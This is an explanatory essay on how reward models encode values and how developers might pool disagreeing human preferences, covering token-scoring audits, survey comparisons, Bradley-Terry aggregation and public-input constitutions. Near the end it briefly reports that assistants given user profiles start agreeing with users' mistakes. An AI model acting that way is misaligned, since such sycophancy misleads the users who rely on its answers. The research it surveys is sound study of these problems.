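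Even with several scores, someone would have to decide which groups get one, which score applies to a user who hasn't chosen, and what to do about a group that likes insulting answers about its neighbours. Keeping several scores has the advantage of making these decisions easier for outsiders to see and for developers to change.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, found a direct method for examining which way a particular reward model leans, and how far. They gave each model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000. Sorting the scores ranks every possible one-token answer from best to worst,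 without sampling.

They did this for ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters that did well on RewardBench. Two came from the same developer. The Gemma-based one ranked "love" at the top, along with "wonder", "hope" and the obscure word "sonder", coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The Llama-based one ranked "freedom" above "love" and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery".

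The lowest scores were more worrying. The Gemma-based model gave them mostly to slurs and words for violence. The Llama-based model gave them mostly to code fragments, but it also gave "homosexuals" −11.31, lower than the −11.06 it gave "jihadists". The researchers suspect that words for minority groups appear unusually often in answers that raters reject as harmful, so a reward model learns to mark down the words themselves. They couldn't confirm this because developers document their training data poorly.

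When the researchers searched for longer answers with the Gemma-based model, sequences containing the word "Jews" scored among the lowest for both the greatest thing ever and the worst thing ever. A low score might be reasonable for the worst thing, but low scores on both questions look like an aversion to the word, whatever the answer means. A policy trained on such scores might learn to avoid mentioning Jews at all.

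The researchers also compared the reward models with people. On the website EloEverything, visitors see two things from Wikipedia, such as bike lanes and sliced bread, and choose which they rank higher. Their 1.8 million choices, made by about 12,500 people, produced a ranking of more than 7,000 items. The researchers had the reward models score the same items as candidates for the greatest thing ever. They measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that both put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

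| Rankings compared | Average Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model and people | 0.29 | about 65% |
| Two reward models | 0.55 | about 78% |

Two random rankings would, on average, have a tau of 0 and put 50% of pairs in the same order. Five of the models gave their highest score to "Unconditional love", one to "Sports bra" and one to the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. All of these models had done well on the same benchmark, so good benchmark scores don't show that reward models are interchangeable.

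Some of the disagreement between the models and the website's visitors is probably harmless. The visitors are not a representative sample, they saw pictures, and they answered a slightly different question. They ranked the universe first, while the models ranked it around 320th, and it is hard to say which ranking is wrong. The result for "Black people" is harder to excuse, because visitors ranked it about 200th and the models ranked it about 6,590th on average.

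Common words also tended to get higher scores than rare ones. This is partly because positive words are more common in English, but in many cases the effect remained after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. Being helpful or harmless doesn't require common words, so the effect most likely comes from the base model, which learned from text in which those words appear more often.

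### What the base model contributes

"Love" and "freedom" came from two reward models with the same developer and comparisons but different base models. In a follow-up, Christian and colleagues tested whether the base model explained the difference. They tested the same ten reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama, on 54 versions of the question. Half the versions asked for the best thing and half for the worst, with small changes in wording such as "ever" or "of all time".

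To group the answers, they used psychologists' word lists for two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency covers a person's own goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion covers relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". In answer to questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing, as it should if the scores reflect values and not just a tendency to score certain words highly.

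The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If both distributions are bell-shaped, a random draw from the higher one is larger than a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time, so the difference is only a tendency. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and 0 agency words.

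The language models showed the same pattern before they were turned into reward models. The researchers computed the implicit reward that would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model. For the original question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 Llama-Gemma pairs. The gap mostly grew with model size, so bigger base models may not solve the problem.

They also checked that their measure could detect a value they had trained into a model. They trained a copy of Gemma to answer such questions with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", then compared it with the original. All ten words ranked highest. More studies of model values should include a test like this, which is currently rare.

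The ten published reward models differ in other ways besides their base model, so comparing them can't show what causes the gap in their values. The researchers therefore trained their own reward models from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stayed the same. With a second dataset, they trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons. More comparisons narrowed the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 to bring the Llama-based and Gemma-based models close together. The choice of dataset made little difference.

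That seems manageable, since InstructGPT's rankings contained at least 200,000 comparisons, but there were exceptions. Reward models based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, leaned even further towards communion than those based on Gemma, and 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap with either of the others. Two reward models by another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, and it may have preserved the base model's leanings too.

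Comparisons can therefore override the base model on a particular value when enough of them bear on it. A typical dataset has plenty of comparisons about clear explanations and working code but probably very few about questions like the daughter's job offer, so the base model may matter more there than the total number of comparisons suggests. Nobody has tested whether a preference for the single word "freedom" over "love" carries over to advice like reply B, though the test would be easy to run.

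### Comparing scores with survey answers

Auditors can also check whose opinions a reward model's scores resemble. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on two datasets that include details about the people who took part. OpinionQA contains answers to 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, with respondents divided into 60 groups by features such as age, income and religion. PRISM contains people's conversations with language models and the feedback they gave.

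The method turns a reward model's scores into shares that can be compared with survey results. Suppose a question asks how much responsibility grown children have for an ageing parent, and the options are "a lot", "some" and "none". The reward model scores each option. Raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total gives three shares that add up to 100%. Elle then measured how far these shares were from a group's real answers. For options with a natural order, the distance depends on how many answers would have to move, and by how many steps, to turn one set of shares into the other. Alignment is 1 minus the ratio of that distance to the largest possible distance, so 1 means a perfect match.

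Here are two imaginary reward models and two imaginary groups. In the first group, 50% of people say "a lot", 30% say "some" and 20% say "none". In the second, 20% say "a lot", 30% say "some" and 50% say "none".

| Scores for the three options | Implied shares | Alignment with first group | Alignment with second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 0.1, 0, −0.1 | 37%, 33%, 30% | 0.88 | 0.82 |

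Both reward models rank the options in the same order, and both match the first group better. But the second looks well aligned with everybody, only because its scores are close together.

On PRISM, alignment with the respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 for the worst reward model to 0.930 for the best. The choice of reward model affected alignment much more than the choice of group did. Some of the difference between reward models may reflect how spread out their scores are. In the audit of one-word answers, the variance of the scores was below 0.001 for one model and about 12 for another.

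Elle puts more weight on how each reward model ranks the groups, from best matched to worst. On OpinionQA, the seven models' rankings were similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They were most similar for groups defined by income (0.91) and political party (0.83), and hardly similar for US citizenship (0.05). The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best. They matched some religious groups and people with strong political views worst.

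This shared order suggests that switching to another reward model would not help the groups at the bottom. But the measure may account for part of the pattern. If 90% of a group say "a lot", 8% "some" and 2% "none", its alignment with the second reward model in the table is only 0.59, even though that model also puts "a lot" first. Groups with one-sided opinions will have low alignment with any reward model whose scores are close together, and people with strong political views often have one-sided opinions. Repeating the analysis using only the order of the options would help.

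Elle also tested whether describing the user could fix a poor match, for example by adding "I was born as a female" before the question or by telling the model to answer as a woman would. Three such methods changed alignment very little, with effect sizes between 0.064 and 0.148, and most reward models matched a group better without the description. So a developer can't rely on a description in the prompt to remove a reward model's leaning.

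A final test used questions that do have a right answer. In one, a Christian and a Muslim both run from the scene of a bombing, and the question is who probably planted the bomb. Without more information, the right answer is that nobody can tell. One reward model never gave that answer the highest score, while another nearly always did. All seven models did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups. People can agree that these are errors without settling disputes about values, so a developer should fix them first.

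### How stable the measurements are

These audits have limits. How a reward model scores a single word is weak evidence of how it would score a paragraph of advice. The ten reward models in the studies of one-word answers all build on Gemma 2 or Llama 3, and Elle gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so none of the results describes the reward models that companies use now. OpinionQA covers only Americans. Companies rarely publish their reward models, so outsiders can't repeat the tests on them.

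More fundamentally, the answers may not reflect anything stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They changed details that shouldn't matter, such as whether the options ran from "very important" down to "not at all important" or the other way round. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two researchers who used different formats could therefore disagree about which country's people a model thinks like.

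In Khan and colleagues' most striking example, GPT-4o had to say whose lives it would favour, with four options and no middle one, and it appeared to value people from some countries more than others. When they added a "no preference" option, it chose that for every pair of countries. They also found that a model's position on one or two cultural dimensions predicted its position on the others little better than chance, and the same was true of real countries. A leaning towards agency therefore wouldn't reveal much about a model's other values.

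Khan and colleagues tested language models that write answers. A reward model avoids some of these problems because it can't refuse to answer and it always gives the same text the same score. But it can still be sensitive to wording. In the first audit of one-word answers, the ranking for "the worst thing ever" was far from the reverse of the ranking for "the best thing ever", and non-committal answers such as "depends" scored well on both. The difference between Llama and Gemma is better supported, because it held up across 54 wordings, in the base models and in new training runs. Elle's comparison with survey groups is more open to this criticism because its main results used only one question format.

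Values remain a concern even when the reward model's scores are unstable. If the model ranks reply A first when the woman writes "my mother" and reply B first when she writes "my mum", its ranking still favors one side each time, but for a reason that nobody would defend.

### Whether the values reach the trained policy

Users talk to the policy and never see the reward model, so its leanings matter only if training passes them on. Training does pass on some of what a reward model favours, such as length and agreement with the user. It can also magnify small differences between scores when the KL penalty is weak.

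The best evidence on moral and political values comes from *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025). The researchers regularly put 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, to Llama and Qwen models (3 to 8 billion parameters) during training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, opposed or neutral on the topic.

Most of the change came from instruction tuning, before any training on preferences. When one Llama model was trained on real conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, reaching roughly that level within the first tenth of this stage. When the same model was trained on a different set of example answers, its neutral share hardly moved and its support for immigration rose by 15 points. The choice of example answers therefore determined much of the model's stance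 before preference training began.

The researchers then used PPO, DPO and SimPO to train on a widely used set of comparisons. SimPO is a relative of DPO that also needs no separate reward model. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| | Oppose | +1 | +6 | 0 |
| Immigration | Support | +11 | +2 | +18 |
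| | Oppose | 0 | +10 | −1 |
| Climate change | Support | +20 | +1 | +27 |
| | Oppose | −1 | +10 | −3 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal. That seems too mild for a rise of 20 or 27 points, but most of the changes are smaller than those from instruction tuning. Their explanation is that the chosen and rejected answers in such datasets usually express similar values, so the comparisons contain little information about which values to prefer. When they built a dataset in which the two answers clearly differed in values, preference training could reshape the model's stance, though the result depended on the training algorithm. So did the results in the table, where the same comparisons moved the model towards support for immigration under PPO and mostly towards opposition under DPO. The choice of algorithm therefore also affects whose values prevail.

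Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible result with a different method in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They used a theory of polite speech from cognitive science to estimate how a language model weighs competing goals when it answers. The model's values shifted most early in training, and the choice of base model and pretraining data had a more lasting effect than the choice of feedback data or training method.

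Values in the comparisons can therefore reach the policy, and the base model affects both the policy and the reward model. But none of these studies measured a reward model's leaning, trained a policy against that model, and then found the same leaning in the policy. Christian and colleagues argue that the preference for agency or communion will show up in trained assistants, but they infer this from the highest-scoring words. If a developer builds the reward model and the policy from the same base model, as often happens, it is also hard to tell which of the two a leaning came from.

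The missing experiment could follow a simple design from *BiasReducer* (2026), which proposes a way to edit unwanted preferences out of a reward model. The study trains two policies from the same starting point, with the same prompts, KL penalty and schedule, using reward models that differ only in their last layer. A separate language model then judges both policies' answers to 100 new prompts. The study looks for needless length, unjustified confidence and sycophancy, but the same design would work for values.

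### A short audit

A developer with access to the reward model could do most of the following in a few weeks:

1. Collect a hundred or so contested questions that users are likely to ask. For each, write down which answer should score higher, or that the answers should tie, and who decided this. Do it before looking at any scores, so that nobody can adjust the target afterwards.
2. Score the whole vocabulary as answers to a few short questions about the best and worst things, in several wordings. Read the top and bottom few hundred words, and look up the names of religious, ethnic and other groups. This is cheap and may turn up problems that nobody thought to test for.
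3. Write full answers to the contested questions that are equally accurate, clear and long but favour different values, and add one that takes no side. Score them, then reword the questions and answers and score them again. Count a leaning as real only if it survives the rewording.
4. Train a copy of the reward model to favour a known value, and check that the audit detects it.
5. Have people from the groups that will use the assistant judge the same answers. Compare their rankings with the reward model's for each group separately, because an average can hide a group that disagrees with most of the rankings.
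6. Where the reward model leans in a way that nobody chose, retrain it with a different base model, then with different raters or instructions, changing one thing at a time to find the source.
7. Train two small policies that differ only in their reward model, and have people read what each of them tells the woman with the job offer.

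## What to do when people disagree

An audit can show which answers a reward model scores highest, but the developer still has to decide which answers it should score highest when people want different things. Suppose 100 people compare two condolence letters. Letter A says that the dead man is with God. Letter B recalls the afternoon he taught the writer to prune roses. Sixty are religious and prefer A, while the other 40 would rather not read about God and prefer B.

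### How 60% becomes 98%

The Bradley-Terry model turns this split into a score gap of 0.41. Training with a KL penalty then multiplies the odds of letter A by e^(gap ÷ β), which is about 58 when β is 0.1. If the reference model writes the two letters equally often, the trained policy writes A about 98% of the time.

The table shows how often the policy writes A for different splits, again with equal reference probabilities:

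| People who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse, because the minority's preference almost disappears from the policy's answers. A small β is one cause, but they emphasize the reference model more. Suppose β is 1, which should preserve the 60:40 split, but the reference model writes B 99 times as often as A. The trained policy then writes A only 1.5% of the time, even though most people prefer A.

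Such lopsided starting points seem to be common. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from two language models, the reference model usually gave one answer a far higher probability than the other. They suspect length is part of the reason, since each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below 1.

Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to e^score, so it writes A 60% of the time and B 40%. But this rule gives some probability to every possible string of text, including nonsense, and one trained model filled its output with the word "thank". The researchers therefore applied the bonus only to answers that are reasonably likely under the reference model. On a model with 7 billion parameters, this cut their measure of mismatch between the policy and the reward model from 2.23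 to 1.57. However, the text became less predictable, which they count as a loss of quality, and the average answer more than doubled in length.

It is also unclear whether a developer should want the policy to match the split. A policy that always writes A gives 60% of people the letter they prefer. One that randomly picks A 60% of the time does so for only 52% of people on average, because the religious readers get their letter 60% of the time and the others get theirs 40% of the time. Matching is more useful when someone wants to learn what people think. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain that asks whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat one, and needs to know if its customers are split 90:10 or 20:80.

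### Three letters and two winners

The outcome can also depend on which other answers people compare. Letter C is correct but stiff. The 60 religious readers rank the letters A, B, C. The other 40 rank them B, C, A, because they would take a stiff letter over a religious one. This is how often each letter wins:

| Letter | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
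| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If raters compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. B scores highest, although a majority prefers A to B. With a β of 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the policy writes B about 95% of the time. Without letter C, it would have written A 98% of the time, even though raters' preferences between A and B are the same in both cases and everyone prefers B to C.

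Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their average win rate, given unlimited comparisons and the freedom to give every answer any score. This is a voting rule known as the Borda count.

The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the scores rank answers by their actual average win rates. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. For letter B, the scores predict wins of 57.6% against A and 82.4% against C, which average 70%, just as in the table. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the two rankings must match. Real reward models have limited data and can't score every answer independently, so they follow this rule only approximately.

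Several choices that look like technical details can change the winner:

- Near-copies. Suppose the language model that writes the candidates produces four versions of letter A that readers like equally. Each version now has an average win rate of 54%, while B's falls to 52%, so A wins. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models often produce many variants of one answer. Some researchers propose reweighting the comparisons to correct for this.
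- Majority labels. Developers often replace a 60:40 split with a single label, "A preferred", before they fit the reward model. A then beats both other letters and comes first. Halpern and colleagues point out that this step replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. An engineer may think of it as removing noise.
- Dishonest raters. If all 60 religious readers falsely claimed to prefer C to B, the average win rates would be 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B. They would get the letter they wanted by lying. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have this incentive, though a rater would have to know quite a lot about the other raters to use it.

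### Why neither winner is neutral

One could choose letter A because most people prefer it to either of the others, or letter B because nobody ranks it last. Average win rates favour answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable, and Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that this rewards blandness. Majority rule has the opposite fault, because 60 people who find a letter slightly nicer can outvote 40 who find it painful.

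Rankings don't show whether that is happening. Here are two imaginary towns in which people give the letters marks out of 10:

| | Religious readers, A and B | Other readers, A and B | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 10 and 8 | 2 and 8 | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| Second town | 10 and 3 | 4 and 6 | 7.6 | 4.2 |

With suitable marks for letter C, the rankings in both towns are the same as before. The comparisons are identical, but B gives higher average satisfaction than A in the first town and lower in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average satisfaction from comparisons alone.

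The researchers illustrate the danger with an assistant that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from poor families. The reward model therefore learns to give higher scores to answers that leave it out. This saves most students a moment's reading, but a few students may lose their chance of going to college. However, the researchers also warn that giving more weight to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

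Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much satisfaction a training method can lose in this way. They divide the highest average satisfaction that any policy could achieve by the average that the method's policy achieves. In the second town, a policy that always wrote B would get 4.2 when 7.6 was possible, a ratio of 1.8. A method's distortion is the largest such ratio across all the situations it might face, so a low distortion guarantees that its policy comes close to the best possible average in every one of them.

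According to Halpern and colleagues, Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use the scores, has the best guarantee. It looks for a policy whose answers no other policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. For the three letters, that policy always writes A. This is the worse choice in the first town, where it gets 6.8 instead of 8.0, but always writing B would lose more in the second. A worst-case guarantee is weak evidence of how a method does on ordinary requests, where people mostly agree.

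### Minimum conditions for a pooling rule

Another approach is to list conditions that any sensible pooling rule should meet. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, calls these axioms. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, test reward models against two of them:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher score.
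- Pairwise majority consistency: if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, the scores follow that ranking.

In the example, the ranking A, B, C agrees with the majority on every pair. Bradley-Terry scores meet the first condition but fail the second, because they put B first even when each answer's score can be set freely.

Ge and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry training can fail both conditions when the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer. An answer that everyone likes less can then get the higher score. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how with a one-voter example, adapted here to letters. A reader cares a great deal about sincerity and very little about length. The first letter is much longer than the second. The third is slightly shorter than the second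 and slightly more sincere, so the reader prefers it to the second. If the total size of the weights is limited, training puts nearly all the weight on length, because the large difference in length affects the loss most. The second letter then scores higher than the third.

Developers don't usually impose such a limit, but disagreement between raters has a similar effect. When raters disagree about which of two answers is better, a large gap between the answers' scores increases the training loss, whichever answer scores higher, and this keeps the weights small.

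A more flexible reward model doesn't guarantee a solution. Hollender and Kraiczy show that polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width above one can still fail. Changing the comparisons looks more promising. For linear rewards, Hollender and Kraiczy recover Pareto optimality in an idealised setting where the comparisons cover all combinations of features evenly and the differences between answers are equally large, although the majority condition can still fail.

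Ge and colleagues also designed a pooling rule that meets both conditions for linear rewards, if a linear reward can represent each rater's own ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) drops that assumption by letting each answer's score deviate slightly from the weighted sum. Those deviations exist only for answers that raters have already judged, so they can't help with new ones. The researchers therefore also train the weighted sum itself to break the conditions less often. On a real dataset that records each rater's judgements separately, this reduced violations by 16% compared with ordinary linear Bradley-Terry training.

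These results are of limited use with thousands of raters, because someone will nearly always disagree and a rule about unanimity will rarely apply. Hollender and Kraiczy concede this and suggest a better use for the rule, treating each written principle as a voter. If a developer trains on judgements of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model should never favour an answer that is worse on all three. Developers can test for this modest requirement.

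### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each answer a range of possible scores in place of a single number. In one version of their method, the reward model outputs a mean and a spread for each answer. The probability that A beats B is then

Φ((mean of A − mean of B) ÷ √(spread of A² + spread of B²))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. A wide spread indicates that something the model can't observe, such as who is judging, affects how people rate the answer. The three letters show how comparisons can reveal this. Letter A beats the lovely letter B and the stiff letter C equally often, which is hard to explain with one score per letter but easy to explain if opinions of A vary widely.

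A developer can then train on a cautious score near the bottom of the range, such as the score a letter has a 99% chance of exceeding. Suppose letter A has a mean of 1.5 and a spread of 3, while letter B has a mean of 1.0 and a spread of 0.5. A has the higher mean, but B has the higher cautious score, at about −0.2 compared with −5.5 for A.

The researchers tested this on Anthropic's public comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, without giving the reward model any label for which of the two each rater had judged. Then they measured how often it gave a harmful answer a higher score than a safe one, on prompts designed to trick assistants into causing harm:

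| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using the cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score nearly halved the failures but lowered accuracy by two points. The method also detected the hidden disagreement. Differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the researchers trained it on the helpfulness comparisons alone, 77% when they used only the harmlessness comparisons, and 53% when they combined the two.

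This is good evidence that the method can detect two conflicting sets of instructions. It is weaker evidence that the method can detect disagreements between people with different values, which are less clear-cut. A range of scores also doesn't show who disagrees or why. And a policy trained on cautious scores will avoid anything that divides people, even a wedding joke that most guests would love.

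### Training for the worst-served group

A developer could also decide that no group should do too badly. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a method for this, MaxMin-RLHF, in 2024. They sort raters into groups that make similar choices, fit a reward model to each group, and train the policy to raise the average reward of whichever group currently has the lowest.

In the first imaginary town, this favours letter B, which gets 8 from both groups, over letter A, which gets 2 from one of them. In the second town, the best policy is a mixture that writes A a third of the time, which gives both groups an average of 5.3. Compared with always writing A, this raises the non-religious readers' average from 4 to 5.3 but lowers the whole town's from 7.6 to 5.3.

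In experiments with fairly small language models, Chakraborty and colleagues reported that the method improved results for minority groups by more than 33% without harming the majority. The second town shows that this won't always be possible. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review, compares the choice to the long-running dispute between utilitarians, who want the highest total welfare, and philosophers such as John Rawls, who give priority to the worst off.

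To find the worst-served group, the developer has to compare scores between groups. But the scores have no natural zero, so adding the same amount to all of one group's scores can change which group appears worst off. The developer needs a shared reference point, such as an answer that everyone finds barely acceptable. Also, if 2% of raters dislike everything the assistant writes, this method would devote the training to them.

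### Fitting the answer to the user

If the assistant knew which letter each person preferred, it could give all 100 people the right one. One way to model these preferences is to represent people and answers as points in the same space and score an answer higher the closer it is to the person. Political scientists have long used such maps to describe voters. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes a method called PAL, which learns a shared map from everyone's comparisons, along with separate rewards for individuals or groups.

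A simpler approach is to describe the user's values in the prompt and have the reward model take them into account. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *EVALUESTEER*. They built 288 imaginary users by combining 18 sets of values, taken from real answers to the World Values Survey, with 16 sets of style preferences, such as warm or cold and wordy or concise. GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers that differed in values, style or both. Six reward models, including general language models acting as judges, had to pick the answer that suited each user. This gave 165,888 comparisons.

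With the full profile of about 200 statements about the user's values, the best model picked the right answer about 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was over 99%. The gap suggests that the models have trouble finding what matters in a long profile. But the 99% figure is partly a result of the design, because the researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose correctly when given just the relevant statements.

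Reasoning step by step helped some models. One user's profile said that God was unimportant to him but that he valued traditional norms for children. On a question about religion, GPT-4.1 Mini chose the answer that affirmed faith when it replied at once, but the more secular answer when it wrote out its reasoning first. Across all profiles, reasoning raised the model's accuracy by 5 or 6 points when it had information about values.

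More worryingly, all six models more often chose an answer in the style the user liked than one that better reflected his values in a style he disliked. The average difference was about 33 points, and it remained significant when the researchers cut the profile to four statements about values and four about style. A religious user who likes warm, chatty answers might therefore get warm, chatty advice that ignores his religion.

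The users and the answers were both artificial, and people don't always want what their survey answers suggest. Ghate and colleagues also point out that a real system would need detailed personal information. They say that users should consent to the use of this information and be able to inspect and delete it. They add that the same technique could help someone push users towards an ideology.

Personalisation would also need limits even with better reward models. An answer may affect someone other than the user. If a religious man asks for a letter to a widow who isn't religious, the letter that suits him will hurt her. An assistant that adapts to a user's values can also start agreeing with the user's mistakes, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found when they added user profiles to prompts. A reasonable limit would let the profile affect tone, emphasis and matters of taste, but not facts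 or what the assistant will help the user do to other people.

### Collecting judgements from more people

None of these methods can represent people whose judgements the developer never collected. Kirk and colleagues tried to include a wider range of people in PRISM, a dataset released in 2024. It links the ratings of 1,500 people from 75 countries to surveys about who they are and what they want from a language model. A developer can use it to check whether people from different backgrounds rate the same kind of answer differently. But PRISM doesn't record which value or stylistic preference led to each choice, so Ghate and colleagues took its prompts and wrote their own answers.

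Meta's Community Alignment dataset, released in 2025, addresses the lack of variety in the answers that raters compare. Its creators found that people in five countries differed from one another much more than the answers of 21 language models did. If a model writes two letters that both avoid religion, even a perfectly representative group of raters can't show that many of them wanted a religious one. The researchers therefore prompted the model to write varied answers, then collected almost 200,000 comparisons of them.

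Any developer who collects comparisons can copy this idea at little cost, but they still have to choose how to pool the wider data. Fitting a single Bradley-Terry score to judgements from five countries gives roughly a Borda count of those judgements. Someone has to decide how much each country counts, and whether people in one country should affect the letters that people in another receive.

### Letting the public write the principles

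The public can also judge general rules, which takes far fewer judgements than comparing individual answers. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an assistant and vote on each other's proposals. The two organisations kept the proposals that had support across groups with different opinions, turned them into a constitution and trained a model on it with AI feedback. They called the method Collective Constitutional AI.

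About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the assistant accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's and did about as well on tests of language, maths and helpfulness.

Keeping only widely supported proposals favors general principles over answers to disputed questions. People who disagree about religion can agree that an assistant should be fair, so "be fair" enters the constitution, but guidance on whether to mention God in a condolence letter doesn't. The answer then depends on the language model that applies the principles. Halpern and colleagues note that a constitution is itself a product of pooling and that someone still has to resolve conflicts between its principles. Anthropic's researchers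 also made many decisions themselves, such as which proposals to merge and how to reword them for training.

OpenAI's collective alignment project (2025) started from its existing rules, the Model Spec. About 1,000 people around the world ranked possible answers to contested prompts, and OpenAI compared their rankings with what its rules implied. It reported that people mostly agreed with the rules, and it changed some of the rules where they disagreed. This approach is better at finding specific conflicts, because people react to actual answers. But the company chose the prompts and decided which objections to accept, so the public's role was advisory.

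### Who should make the decision

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should draw on voting theory. It gives an example in which the same rankings produce different results under different voting rules. Developers who fit a single score already use such a rule, usually without having chosen it. With the theory, they can at least identify the rule and when it goes wrong, as it did with the three letters.

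But it can't determine which rule they should use. Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that, with three or more options, no method of turning people's rankings into a collective ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. One of them is that the order of A and B should depend only on how people rank A against B. The Borda count violated this condition when letter C was added.

In his lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert points out that voting theory takes people's rankings as given, but preferences change with the wording of the question, the context and time. The same person might prefer one of two letters on a Sunday and the other on a Tuesday. Lambert is one of Conitzer and Freedman's co-authors, so he evidently doesn't think this makes the theory useless. But before designing a rule to resolve a disagreement, a developer should check whether it persists when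 the same people judge again.

Others would have developers decide themselves, publish the decision and answer for the results. A company can write consistent rules, correct a bad one within days and be held responsible when something goes wrong, while an anonymous crowd of raters can't be held responsible. But outsiders can't check whether the company follows its own rules. Lambert notes that OpenAI publishes its intended behaviour, but that the link from those rules to the training data and the finished model remains largely unaudited. Until someone independent can examine that link, outsiders can hold the company responsible mainly for the rules it publishes.

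A third view is that users should decide, within bounds. This accommodates both groups in the town, neither of which is wrong about condolence letters, and the developer doesn't have to rule on most disagreements. But someone still has to set the bounds and the default, and the same dispute arises over both.

User choice seems right for most matters of taste, where the person who chooses also lives with the result. Pooling the public's views matters most for the bounds and the defaults, because people can't easily opt out of them. For those, a developer could run the comparisons through both a Borda count and a majority rule. Where the winners differ, people should review the case and publish a reason for the choice.

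### What developers have adopted by 2026

Practice has changed less than the research. Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces comparisons to a chosen and a rejected answer before training on them. Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent systems also turn split judgements into single labels by majority vote and discard the size of the split as noise.

Public input has had some influence, though the companies decided what to adopt. Anthropic added one principle from the public's constitution, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for Claude 3 in 2024. OpenAI revised parts of its Model Spec after its survey.

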